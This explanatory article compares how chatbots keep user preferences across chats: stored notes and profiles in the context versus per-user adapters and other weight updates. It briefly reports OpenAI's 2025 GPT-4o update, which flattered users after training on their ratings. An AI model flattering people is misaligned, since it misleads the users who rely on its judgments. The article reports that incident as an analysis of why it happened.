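# Chat memory and weight updates: when lasting, user-shaped behavior counts as instruction and when as training

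## Two ways a chatbot can keep behaving as a user wants

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a product built around a large language model, a program that continues text. Personalization means making the chatbot answer different people differently, and it is lasting if it carries over into a user's later conversations. Developers can produce lasting personalization in two main ways. They can store text about the user and add it to the model's prompt later, or they can change the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) describes the same two ways to give a language model any new information.

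### Weights, context and the new chat

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside it that determine how it responds to any input. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual number between a billion and a trillion; GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has 175 billion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as large sets of these numbers and the code that uses them. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed while people use the model.

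The context is the text that a model receives for one reply. It includes the user's latest message, the conversation so far, instructions from the developer that the user usually does not see, and any stored notes. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A Claude token is about three and a half English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The context has a maximum size, which for the current flagship Claude models is a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

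Weights and context meet in a calculation, the forward pass. The software turns each token of the context into a list of numbers, combines those lists with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which has somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries. A last step converts the scores into probabilities. The result has a compact notation:

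P_θ(next token | context)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the bar means "given". The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the calculation again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 forward passes. Aboulalaâ points out that identical prompts can get different answers because the draw is random. The weights do not change as the context grows.

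It follows that talking to a chatbot does not, by itself, teach the model anything. When the user opens a new chat, the old conversation is no longer in the context, and the weights are what they were before. The programmer Simon Willison set out to correct the opposite belief. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in the hope of training a better bot, all of it wasted effort. Even inside a single chat, continuity comes from repetition. Developers who build on Claude send the whole conversation again with every turn, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. (A feature now in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the transcript between turns, but they delete it within an hour of its last use, and what they hold is text.)

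Willison also quotes an Anthropic engineer who said that in 2024 the company ran Claude on tens of thousands of servers, each with the same unchanging model file. Weights that serve every user of a model in this way are shared weights. One person's wish can outlast the chat only if something carries it into later contexts or into weights.

### How training changes the weights

Training is a long series of small changes to the weights, which together lower an error. In the first stage, pretraining, the error measures how badly the model predicts the next token of existing text. OpenAI gives as an example a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". Suppose the text goes on with "right", and the model had given "right" a probability of 0.01. The error for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, here about 4.6. A probability of 0.5 would have brought it down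 to about 0.7, and certainty would have brought it to zero. Developers then apply one rule over and over:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

In symbols, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. The gradient has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the error would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. If the entry is positive, a larger weight would make the prediction worse, so the update lowers the weight; if the entry is negative, the update raises it. The step size, or learning rate, keeps the change small because the gradient describes the error reliably only near the current weights. For example, with a step size of 0.0002 and a gradient entry of 3, a weight of 0.5000 would become 0.4994.

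Calculating the gradient over a whole corpus before every change would take far too much computation. Developers instead apply the rule to one small random batch of examples after another, so the weights change many times in one run. Most use refinements of the rule, such as Adam, that adapt the step to each weight. Each step changes the weights slightly, without adding a separate entry for the sentence that caused the change.

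Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on additional data, often to give it a particular manner or skill. Some fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, and some uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model produces several responses to a prompt, and the company rates them using reward signals, then updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. User ratings can be one of these signals.

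An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for one purpose or user and adds to a base model without changing the model's own weights. The most common design, low-rank adaptation, comes from *LoRA* (2021), which reduced the number of weights to train for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000.

### One request in three forms

Suppose a user shows a chatbot drafts of short stories and wants criticism of the writing without praise first. One sentence is enough to request this for today's chat. But the user does not want to type that sentence every week, and there are quite different ways to make the chatbot keep following the preference.

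The simplest way is for the product to save a note, for example that the user wants criticism of drafts with no praise first, and add it to the context of later chats. In Anthropic's example, a preference that a user states on a Tuesday appears in a new conversation on Thursday, before the user's first message. A product function that does this is a memory feature, and a single stored note, usually one the user asked for, is a saved memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved memories, past chats and custom instructions among the sources that can shape a reply. The model uses the same weights for every user, so only the added text makes this user's replies different from a stranger's.

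A developer could instead train an adapter for this one user. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for programmers. It extracts facts and preferences from simulated working conversations, turns them into practice dialogues and trains a LoRA adapter on those, a job short enough to run overnight. The data includes a preference much like the writer's, that the assistant should change only the code it was asked to change and mention other problems without touching them. The researchers tested the adapted model with only the question in its context, so no note could supply the answer. In May 2026, Dennis and colleagues wrote that the major platforms never updated weights for individual users, so the personal adapter was then still a research design that the writer could not switch on in a leading chatbot.

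The writer could instead press the thumbs-down button, without explaining why, every time a reply opens with a compliment. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user rates a reply, the company may train on the entire conversation around it, even if the user has opted out of training. The developer pools these ratings with everyone else's and uses them in reinforcement learning, which changes the shared weights. The writer's preference then lasts only to the extent that other people's ratings agree with it. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. Training on the average then favors directness, and the 40% get a model that suits them badly.

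Pooled ratings can move a model away from what an individual rater wants. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. Among several changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that such feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem, though it blamed the combination of changes rather than the ratings alone. A writer who had rated praise down for months could have received more of it that weekend. OpenAI changed both the context and the weights to fix the problem. It rewrote the model's hidden instructions late that Sunday night, and the next day it began returning users to the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

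One request may persist in both ways. For personal accounts with the setting "Improve the model for everyone" switched on, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models, so the sentence about criticism could be stored in a saved memory and also end up in a training set. Gârbacea expects deliberate mixtures to work best, with text in the context for immediate needs and training for stable, long-term preferences. Under that division, a settled preference for blunt criticism would move from a saved note into the model's weights.

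### Instruction or training?

The note changes the context, to the right of the bar, while the adapter and the pooled ratings change the weights, θ. Either way, the user sees only a reply that starts with criticism. The two routes can also produce similar replies. Zhang and colleagues prepared a small model so that one training step on a piece of text would affect its answers as if the text were in the context. The training step recovered part of the context's effect on most tasks and nearly all of it on some. When a user's wish has a lasting effect, then, what determines whether the system is following an instruction or has been changed by training?

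One answer, the storage thesis, is that an influence is instruction if it is held in context and training if it is held in weights. The writer's note would then be instruction, and the personal adapter and the pooled ratings would be training.

A rival answer, the three-property thesis, uses three criteria instead of where the data is stored: inspectability (how far a person can find out what is stored and how it affects the answers), reversibility (how completely and how easily someone can remove it) and per-user scope (whether a user's data affects only that user's conversations). On this view, a personal adapter that its owner could examine, delete and keep to their own chats might be in the same category as the note, while a stored profile that nobody could read or remove might not.

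Whether the behavior counts as instruction or training matters partly because people need to understand the product correctly. Willison worried about companies that ban chatbots, and lawmakers who might regulate them, because they believe a model instantly memorizes whatever people type. The distinction also affects who is responsible for the behavior. Suppose that a year later the same user pastes in a eulogy for a parent, and the chatbot opens with a list of the eulogy's faults. If the behavior is an instruction, the system has applied the user's own standing request too widely, and the user can narrow or withdraw it. If it is a disposition of the system, the chatbot now tends to criticize first whether or not anyone is still asking for that, and the people who chose the training are more responsible.

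OpenAI took that second position about its flattering update. Users had supplied the ratings, but OpenAI wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly." Responsibility for a personal adapter is harder to assign because the user supplied the preference, while the developer decided which facts to extract, how to train on them and what to check afterwards. Dennis and colleagues did not measure whether their adapters altered the base model's refusals or other safety behavior. If an adapter did, a writer who asked for blunt criticism would also get a change in safety behavior that nobody had requested.

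## How memory features record a user and bring the record into a new chat

A memory feature takes four steps to carry the writer's preference for criticism without praise into a new chat. Something prompts the product to make a record, a user or a model writes it, the company stores it between chats, and software puts some or all of it into the context of a later chat. ChatGPT is a good main example because OpenAI has changed most of these steps since 2024 and users have donated their chat histories to researchers.

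### Saved memories

OpenAI began testing saved memories in February 2024 and launched them that April. Suppose the writer types, "Remember that I want criticism of my drafts with no praise first." The model responds by calling a tool, which is ordinary software that a model can operate by writing a message in a set format. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this tool in donated chat histories under the name "bio". The model writes the memory and sends it to the tool, which stores it and returns a short confirmation. The note is therefore in the model's words, usually in the third person: "User wants criticism of drafts with no praise first."

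The account then holds a list of such sentences. *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System* (Khemani, 2026) reports on a year spent working out from the outside how chatbots handle memory. According to Khemani, the software added the whole list to the context of every conversation without first selecting the relevant notes. The writer's note would be there whether the question was about a short story or a tax form, and the model had to determine whether the note was relevant while computing its reply.

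OpenAI has given two descriptions of what led ChatGPT to save a memory. When the feature was announced in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. In one example, a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish and later gets a jellyfish on the child's birthday card. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) later described saved memories as dependent on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore.

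The second way was far more common. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States, and found that users had explicitly requested only 84, or 4%. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. So it is misleading to define saved memories as notes that users usually asked for, as OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* still does.

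Both figures probably understate how often users wanted something to last. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "store", and Zaman and Hoque added equivalents in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. If the writer had typed "from now on, start with the problems", the search would have missed it, and the note would have counted as the model's own initiative. Still, the share of requested notes would come close to half only if there were a very large number of such messages.

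Most of the unrequested notes had some basis in what people wrote. Dash and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, compare each memory with the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One weakly supported memory was "User likes Nirvana", saved after someone asked for "bands like Nirvana". The 4% figure is likely too high, because some of those memories came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had not seen.

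A note can be accurate when the model writes it but become misleading because it stays in memory. Zaman and Hoque found that symptoms people had mentioned while seeking advice were recorded as continuing conditions, for instance that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They attribute this to background synthesis, but their records came from the bio tool, so the model wrote these notes during the chats.

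### From a list of notes to a profile

In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as on the list. OpenAI did this with the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that reads a user's conversations and writes a profile of the user from them. Neither the user nor the model in the current chat has to decide whether a remark is worth keeping.

Khemani got ChatGPT to print such a profile of him with a specially worded prompt, which sometimes took several attempts. The profile had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens, was dense with keywords, and covered his personal life and current work, among other topics. From what he observed, the process revised the profile every few days, and the software put the current version into each new conversation. OpenAI has not guaranteed any of these figures, and a profile from one account may not be typical.

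With dreaming, a record can form even if the writer never says "remember". The writer might complain in March that a reply was all cushioning, ask in April for "just the problems" with two stories, and thank the chatbot in May for being hard on a third. Each remark concerns only the chat it appears in, but a background process could combine them into a line such as "Prefers blunt criticism of fiction, dislikes praise", which would then affect replies to stories the writer had not yet begun.

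The record also became less stable. OpenAI keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, but details drawn from past chats can change as the system updates what seems useful. For example, a later revision of the profile might shorten the writer's preference to "likes direct feedback" and lose the part about praise. OpenAI therefore recommends saved memories for anything a user wants ChatGPT to always keep in mind.

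Khemani describes a loop in which the profile shapes new conversations, and those conversations supply the material for the next profile. Dash and colleagues found a possible trace of this in the older saved memories. On average, 47% of the tokens in a memory also occurred in the message that triggered it. The overlap rose to 63% when they compared the memory with all the user's messages in that conversation, and to 84% when they added the user's earlier conversations and memories. They suggest that old memories may influence new ones, but the overlap would have risen anyway because a longer text contains more words to match.

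OpenAI rebuilt dreaming in June 2026. OpenAI says the earlier version, which supplemented saved memories, was never good enough to work alone. The new version keeps a broader summary up to date and accounts for the passage of time, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can see and correct a summary of what it holds, but that summary doesn't include everything. Where the option is available, they can also switch back to the explicit list, which OpenAI now calls legacy saved memories.

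OpenAI tested its 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems on prompts that needed remembered information. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% to 67.9% and then 82.8%. The rate for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the rate for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. The preference score is the one that matters for the writer, and the rebuilt system still failed to follow preferences more than a quarter of the time.

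### Getting the record into the context

The simplest method is to load the record in advance, as ChatGPT did with the list and then with the profile. This avoids the risk that a search will miss something relevant, but the operator has to process the same text in every conversation. Khemani points out that lengthening the profile and revising it more often both take more computing power, so a company with a limited supply has to trade one against the other.

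The alternative is retrieval. The model writes a search query, software compares the query with stored text, and the best matches join the context before the model continues its reply. Some systems match keywords. Others use dense retrieval, in which a separate model converts the query and each stored passage into vectors (lists of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

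similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the vector for the query and d the vector for a stored passage. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. The query, about the ending of a story, is (0.8, 0.6), the note about criticism of drafts is (0.6, 0.8), and a note about a milk allergy is (0.6, −0.8). All three have length 1, so the similarity is just the sum of the products of corresponding entries. For the criticism note it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and for the allergy note it is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The software returns the criticism note and leaves out the allergy note.

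However, closeness in meaning is an imperfect guide to what the user wants. A eulogy for a parent is also a draft, so the search could well return the note for that too. And if the writer pastes in a story with only the words "what do you think?", the model may not search at all, and then the preference has no effect.

ChatGPT now combines the two methods. Khemani found that OpenAI had added a tool that searches past conversations and returns summaries in response to queries the model writes. OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when relevant context is likely to improve the response. The sources can include files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT can also use remembered details to reword a web search, such as by narrowing a restaurant search to fit a dietary preference.

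Custom instructions are a separate source. The user writes them in the settings to tell ChatGPT what it should know and how it should respond. If the writer put the request there, a model would not have to choose to record it.

### Claude and Gemini in late 2026

Anthropic arrived at a similar combination but started with search. In August 2025, according to Khemani, Claude could search past chats on request but started each conversation with no information about the user. In September, Anthropic added a running profile of about 1,000 tokens, revised every 24 hours. Only a small number of business customers still have that version.

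The current design dates from August 25, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude now adds to memory during the chat instead of summarizing conversations after they end. Each record is a short file on one topic that users can read and edit. Users can say "remember this", but Claude also saves things unprompted. On paid plans, a separate function searches past chats and retrieves relevant passages.

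Claude also divides memory by project, a workspace for related chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude in a project uses that project's memory and the memory from chats outside projects, but nothing from other projects. If the writer asked for blunt criticism only inside a project for a novel, that request would not carry over to a project for a parent's funeral.

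By default, Claude does not store information about sensitive topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics. Users can allow this, for example so that meal plans account for a gluten allergy, and they then see a notice each time Claude saves sensitive information. Claude does not store some information, such as immigration status and criminal history, even if the user asks. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details unless the user asked it to, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the stored memories of 35% of their participants. Their study did not cover Claude, so it does not show how well Anthropic's stricter default works.

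Google's Gemini draws on the widest range of material. In August 2025 it began to use past chats without the user saving them one by one (Android Authority, 2025). In January 2026 Google added Personal Intelligence, which can also use Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Those connections are off by default, according to *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026). The profile Gemini builds from chats depends on a different setting, Keep Activity, which is on by default for adults. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a new summary of this profile that paying users in the United States can edit.

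*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that a person's emails and photos alone often exceed Gemini's million-token context by orders of magnitude. Google handles this with "context packing", which finds the material relevant to the current question and condenses it to fit. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model searches the user's email for the hotel booking and past restaurant reservations, then bases its recommendations on what it finds. Much of this record is bookings, receipts and photographs that the user never meant as information for a chatbot.

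### Where the process goes wrong

Saved facts can go out of date. Khemani's saved memories included a line saying that he was going to Bengaluru, and the software was still adding it to his conversations when he was in San Francisco. Dreaming can fix some errors of this kind, such as a July trip still listed as upcoming in August, but it cannot revise the record using events it has no data about. Khemani's profile listed trips to both Thailand and Turkey on overlapping dates in 2025. He had discussed the two countries with ChatGPT as alternatives, then chose Thailand in a conversation with his partner. The bookings were in his email, which he had connected, but the process did not use them to correct the profile.

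Using more data also introduces new errors, and Venkatachary lists several for Gemini. The model may see a confirmation email for a book but miss that the user returned it the next day. It may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. Corrections do not always work either, so a user who says "I don't usually eat steak" may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

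Memory features can also attach a fact to the wrong person. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes a parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms and weeks later gets productivity advice designed for someone with attention difficulties. Woodward's example is a parent whose hundreds of golf-course photos suggest a love of golf, when the parent was there for a son who plays. People who share an account can cause the same confusion. If the writer pastes in a teenager's school essay and asks for gentle comments, a background process might treat the request as a change in the writer's own preference.

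A remembered fact can be true, current and about the right person but still irrelevant to the request. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. It later brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule and again when he complained about a bad day at work. It also mentioned his diet when he asked for restaurants on vacation. This is one user's experience, but Google acknowledges the same problem in Gemini and calls it "tunnel vision". Venkatachary gives the example of a coffee lover who asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops.

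Del Rosario had mentioned his divorce to the chatbot for one purpose. If the record includes only the divorce and not that purpose, the model has to infer from each new question whether the divorce matters. The writer's note has the same weakness if it includes "criticism with no praise first" but leaves out that this was about short stories.

### Commands, facts and guesses

OpenAI distinguishes three forms a remembered preference can take. "Don't bring up Stan again" is an instruction about how to respond. "I'm vegetarian" states a preference or constraint, and "I live near San Francisco" implies one, since the user presumably wants local suggestions. The last two are facts, and the model has to work out from them what to do. Memory features also store guesses about things the user never stated, such as Khemani's trip to Turkey or the liking for Nirvana.

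Only the commands look like instructions. A vegetarian may welcome vegetarian recipes, but "I'm vegetarian" does not tell the chatbot to do anything, and Del Rosario did not tell his chatbot to keep mentioning the divorce. Under the storage thesis, all of these entries still count as instruction because they reach the model as text in its context.

The wording of an entry often doesn't show whether the user stated it or the system inferred it. "User likes Nirvana" has the same form as "User is vegetarian", although one is a guess and the other is something the person said. Commands can take this form too. "User wants criticism of drafts with no praise first" could be the model's note of an explicit request, or a background process could have inferred it from three months of complaints and thanks. If the rest of the context is the same, the model calculates the same probabilities, so the user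 is equally likely to get a blunt reply whether or not they asked for one.

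## How a user's facts and preferences are written into model weights

A saved note affects the model only while the software keeps adding it to the context. If the writer's preference for criticism without praise were in the weights, the model would open with a story's problems even when its context contained only the story. As of late 2026, no major assistant is known to change weights for an individual user. *User as Engram* (Li, June 2026) describes memory files and retrieval as the dominant methods in deployed systems, and the memory designs that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in mid-2026 still work by storing text.

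### The arithmetic of an adapter

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. At each layer the software multiplies a list of numbers x, computed from the text so far, by a matrix W and passes the result on. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the entries of W. With the method in *LoRA*, W stays fixed, and training finds two thin matrices, B and A, whose product acts as a correction:

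output = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Each has 65,536 weights, so training adjusts 131,072 weights in total, 128 times fewer than W contains.

In exchange, the adapter can make fewer kinds of change. Multiplying by A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and multiplying by B turns those 16 into 4,096 corrections, so the adapter's entire effect on that matrix's output passes through 16 numbers. This limit hardly mattered for the tasks in *LoRA*, where a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3, even though the full dimension is 12,288.

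Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same probabilities as the base model. Gradient updates change only A and B, so one copy of W can serve every user. The software adds a user's small file when that user sends a request.

The small file makes it practical to store separate weights for each user. *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) gives figures for a model with 11 billion weights. A full copy takes 45 gigabytes, so a million users would need 45,000 terabytes. A rank-8 adapter takes 55 megabytes, or 55 terabytes for a million users. Running the adapters is harder because servers usually process many requests together, and each request may need a different W + BA. The software can keep BA separate from W and choose the right adapter for each request, but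 this is somewhat slower.

### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, made an early case for giving every user an adapter. They called their system OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User", where PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. They wanted users to be able to own their personal weights and expected an adapter to pick up habits that a search through old documents would miss.

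In one study, researchers first used other people's data to train a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on each of several tasks from LaMP, a benchmark in which a model has to predict things such as how many stars a user gave a product or what headline a journalist wrote. They then took the 100 users with the longest histories and trained an adapter on each one's history. Adding the adapters to retrieval improved the results by about 2.5% on average, and adding them to written profiles of the users improved them by about 7%.

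The adapters helped most when the history contained nothing close to the current question. In one test, the model had to pick which of two papers a researcher had cited. When Tan and colleagues left only the 100 least relevant items in each history, accuracy with retrieval fell to 62.6% from 65.9%, which was also the model's accuracy with no personal data. Accuracy with the adapter stayed at 68.3%. Retrieval still did better than the adapter at paraphrasing tweets, however, even with the irrelevant history.

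OPPU trains on what users themselves wrote or chose, but half of a chat history is the chatbot's text. The writer's transcripts are full of replies that begin with a compliment, followed by the writer's complaints about them. An adapter trained to reproduce those replies would learn the habit the writer wants to stop.

### Turning conversations into practice

Dennis and colleagues avoid this problem by writing new training dialogues. In the first stage, Claude Sonnet 4 reads the conversations three times and extracts facts, preferences and corrections. In the second, the same model writes 20 dialogues for each item, each with one question and one answer. It writes several because a model trained on a single statement of a fact often cannot produce it when a question uses different words. In the third stage, the software trains a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, going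 through all the dialogues eight times.

For the writer, the first stage might produce the line "User wants criticism of drafts with no praise first." In one of the 20 dialogues, a user pastes the opening of a story, and the reply begins, "The second paragraph repeats the first." Suppose the untrained model gave that beginning a low probability and "What a lovely opening" a higher one. Each pass then changes A and B to make the blunt beginning more likely. Afterwards, the writer can paste a story into a new chat without the preference taking up space in the context.

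The practice dialogues also determine how broadly the preference applies. The extracted line mentions drafts, so the model that generates the dialogues has to choose which kinds to include. If its 20 examples include a wedding speech or a eulogy, the adapter will learn to be blunt about those too, even though the writer never mentioned eulogies. With a saved note, the model would at least have to determine whether the preference applied when a eulogy arrived.

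Dennis and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated conversations about software projects, each between 50,000 and 65,000 tokens long, and drew 1,146 questions from them. They compared the adapters with repeated summarizing, which coding assistants use when a conversation outgrows the context. Three times, the software summarized the conversation to a sixth of its length and then added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. The model then answered questions about the original conversation.

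| What the question was about | No information | After three rounds of summarizing | Adapter, nothing in context | Full conversation in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's preferences (184 questions) | 31.8% | 62.0% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Corrected mistakes (154) | 9.1% | 36.3% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Project facts (808) | 7.7% | 31.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% |
| All questions | 11.8% | 36.8% | 80.4% | 90.1% |

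The adapters retained more than twice as much as the summaries and scored within ten points of a model with access to the whole conversation. They did especially well on preferences, the category that includes the writer's request. Most of the loss from summarizing came in the first round, which lowered the overall score to 43.2%.

Summarizing is a weak baseline, though, because each summary had to leave out most of the text, and the lost details could not be recovered. Dennis and colleagues did not test a memory feature that stores the extracted facts and searches them, which would avoid this problem. They also used Claude Sonnet 4 to create the conversations, extract the facts, write the practice dialogues, pick the test questions and judge the answers, so the training material may have resembled the test questions more closely than it would resemble a real user's questions.

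The judge checked only whether an answer contained the expected information, which is closer to testing whether the model knows a preference than whether it acts on that preference in every reply. Dennis and colleagues also did not measure general ability or safety behavior.

Dennis and colleagues proposed the overnight schedule but did not run it in their experiment. After every round, they trained a fresh adapter on facts from all the conversations so far, so a product built this way would have to keep either the conversations or the extracted facts as text. Training took an hour and a half on a data-center chip and about eight hours on a consumer graphics card. They estimated that training on rented hardware would cost around $5 per user per night. At that price, a service with a million users would spend $5 million every night, which helps explain why companies prefer notes.

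### Adapters against text memories

In *On the Way to LLM Personalization*, Magister, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) compared training a model on information from conversations with searching saved text. They generated questions and answers about 100 short conversations and trained an adapter for Llama 3 8B on them, one conversation at a time, so that the system could discard each conversation afterward. They then asked yes-or-no questions about what the user and the model had discussed. The adapter answered 81.5% correctly, compared with 50% for always answering "no". A keyword search over the same generated questions and answers scored 83.5%, and a search over the full conversations scored 86.5%.

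The results also depended on the number of training passes over each conversation. Ten passes worked best. With 20 passes and the same prompt, the model produced incoherent sentences and scored zero. Magister and colleagues checked general ability, and most of the standard test scores fell, but by less than two points.

The gap between retrieval and adapters was much wider in Salemi and Zamani's experiment, an early systematic comparison on the LaMP tasks. Retrieval improved results by 14.92% on average, adapters by 1.07%, and both together by 15.98%. Raising the adapters' rank from 8 to 64 made little difference. Adapters helped more when a user had more data, but in the tweet task the average history was only 16 tweets.

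*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) reports the opposite result. It uses data from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds. The model had to find such a reply among dozens that had not persuaded the same author. On a combined score out of 100, Llama 3.1 8B reached 26.6 with no personal data, 26.9 with the author's most recent conversations in its context, 27.1 with a written summary of the author, and 31.2 with an adapter trained on the author's history.

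Zhang and colleagues then tested their full system with the wrong person's history and adapter. Scores fell, most of all when the substitute was similar to the person they replaced. The researchers attribute this larger drop to the system confidently applying the wrong preferences, because people with similar posting histories can still find different replies persuasive. So at least some of what the adapters held was specific to one person, rather than general information about which replies are popular.

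Two newer comparisons found that the ranking of adapters and retrieval depends on the task, even with the same model. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, tested OPPU-style adapters and retrieval on Qwen3-8B. The adapters' predictions of product ratings were off by 0.35 stars on average, against 0.62 for retrieval. For news headlines and academic paper titles, retrieval produced text that shared more words with what the user had actually written. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, found much the same split on Llama 3.1 8B. In their tests, adding retrieval to adapters also lowered accuracy at choosing movie tags from 67.9% to 54.2%, although Tan and colleagues had found combinations to be best overall.

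Much of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. A search can nearly solve a question such as "Did we discuss this?" by finding the one conversation that contains the answer. Predicting which argument will persuade someone next takes a pattern across many past cases, and training can draw on all of them at once. In *PRIME*, the text methods gave the model three earlier conversations or a summary, while the average author had a history of more than 180 conversations.

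The task used to train an adapter also matters. Salemi and Zamani trained their adapters for the citation test to write paper abstracts, because the histories contained no examples of the choice the test required. These adapters scored 50.6% at best, barely above chance, while retrieval reached 67.2%. In *PRIME*, an adapter trained on the ranking task itself scored 31.2, but another trained on the same person's history with a different task scored 25.5, which was worse than no personalization. Tan and colleagues gave their adapters a better start by training the base model on each task first and choosing users with long histories.

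Nearly all of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The models behind the leading chatbots are far more capable and may make better use of a profile in their context, so the results are weak evidence of which method would work better in ChatGPT or Claude.

The writer's preference, "criticism with no praise first," fits easily in a note that a capable model can follow, so an adapter would be needlessly elaborate. An adapter might do more with preferences that the writer has never put into words. For example, two hundred past exchanges could show that the writer revises a scene after a comment about pacing but ignores comments about adjectives. A summary might well miss that pattern. *PRIME* addresses a similar problem.

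The writer could also ask for the opposite on a particular day, for example by pasting in a eulogy and typing "please be warm about this one". Song and colleagues found that explicit style requests weakened the personalization that existing methods had achieved, and that requests for a warm or critical tone weakened it most. They regard this as a failure and call it "personalization collapse", but the writer with the eulogy would probably welcome the weaker personalization.

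### Writing a fact at an address

An adapter changes calculations throughout the model in order to store even one fact. Li's method instead uses a model with a built-in lookup table, a design called Engram that comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At a few of the model's layers, a fixed formula converts the last few tokens into row numbers. The software fetches those rows from the table and adds their contents to the numbers passing through the layer:

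addition = α × Ve

Here e stands for the fetched rows, V is a matrix set during pretraining, and α is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the result gets through. The rows are weights like any others, and in an ordinary Engram model they hold general knowledge.

Li's example is a user named Maya whose cardiologist is Dr. Elena Vasquez. To store this, the system needs the words that should trigger the fact, such as "my cardiologist is", and the answer that should follow. The formula gives about 16 rows for the trigger, and the system calculates new contents for those rows that make the answer the likely next text. A direct calculation takes less than a millisecond, and a more accurate version with a few gradient steps takes about a second. For users with more than about 30 facts, Li's system adjusts the rows for all the facts together, because rows active at the same time can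 interfere with each other.

Maya's rows then form a small private table of about 88 kilobytes for 100 facts, compared with 14.2 megabytes for an adapter in the same experiments. When Maya sends a request, the server writes her rows into the model, computes the reply and puts the original rows back. The rest of the model is the same for everyone.

The method depends heavily on exact wording. When a question repeated the stored words, retrieval was almost perfect, while the Engram model's first choice for the next token was correct 68% of the time. A reworded question leads to different rows in the table, so Li also stored each fact under every wording that users seemed likely to use. The model then got 96.9% of reworded questions right, compared with 75% for the best retrieval system. These scores count only the first token of the answer. Recall fell as the table filled, to 35% with 1,000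 facts for one user.

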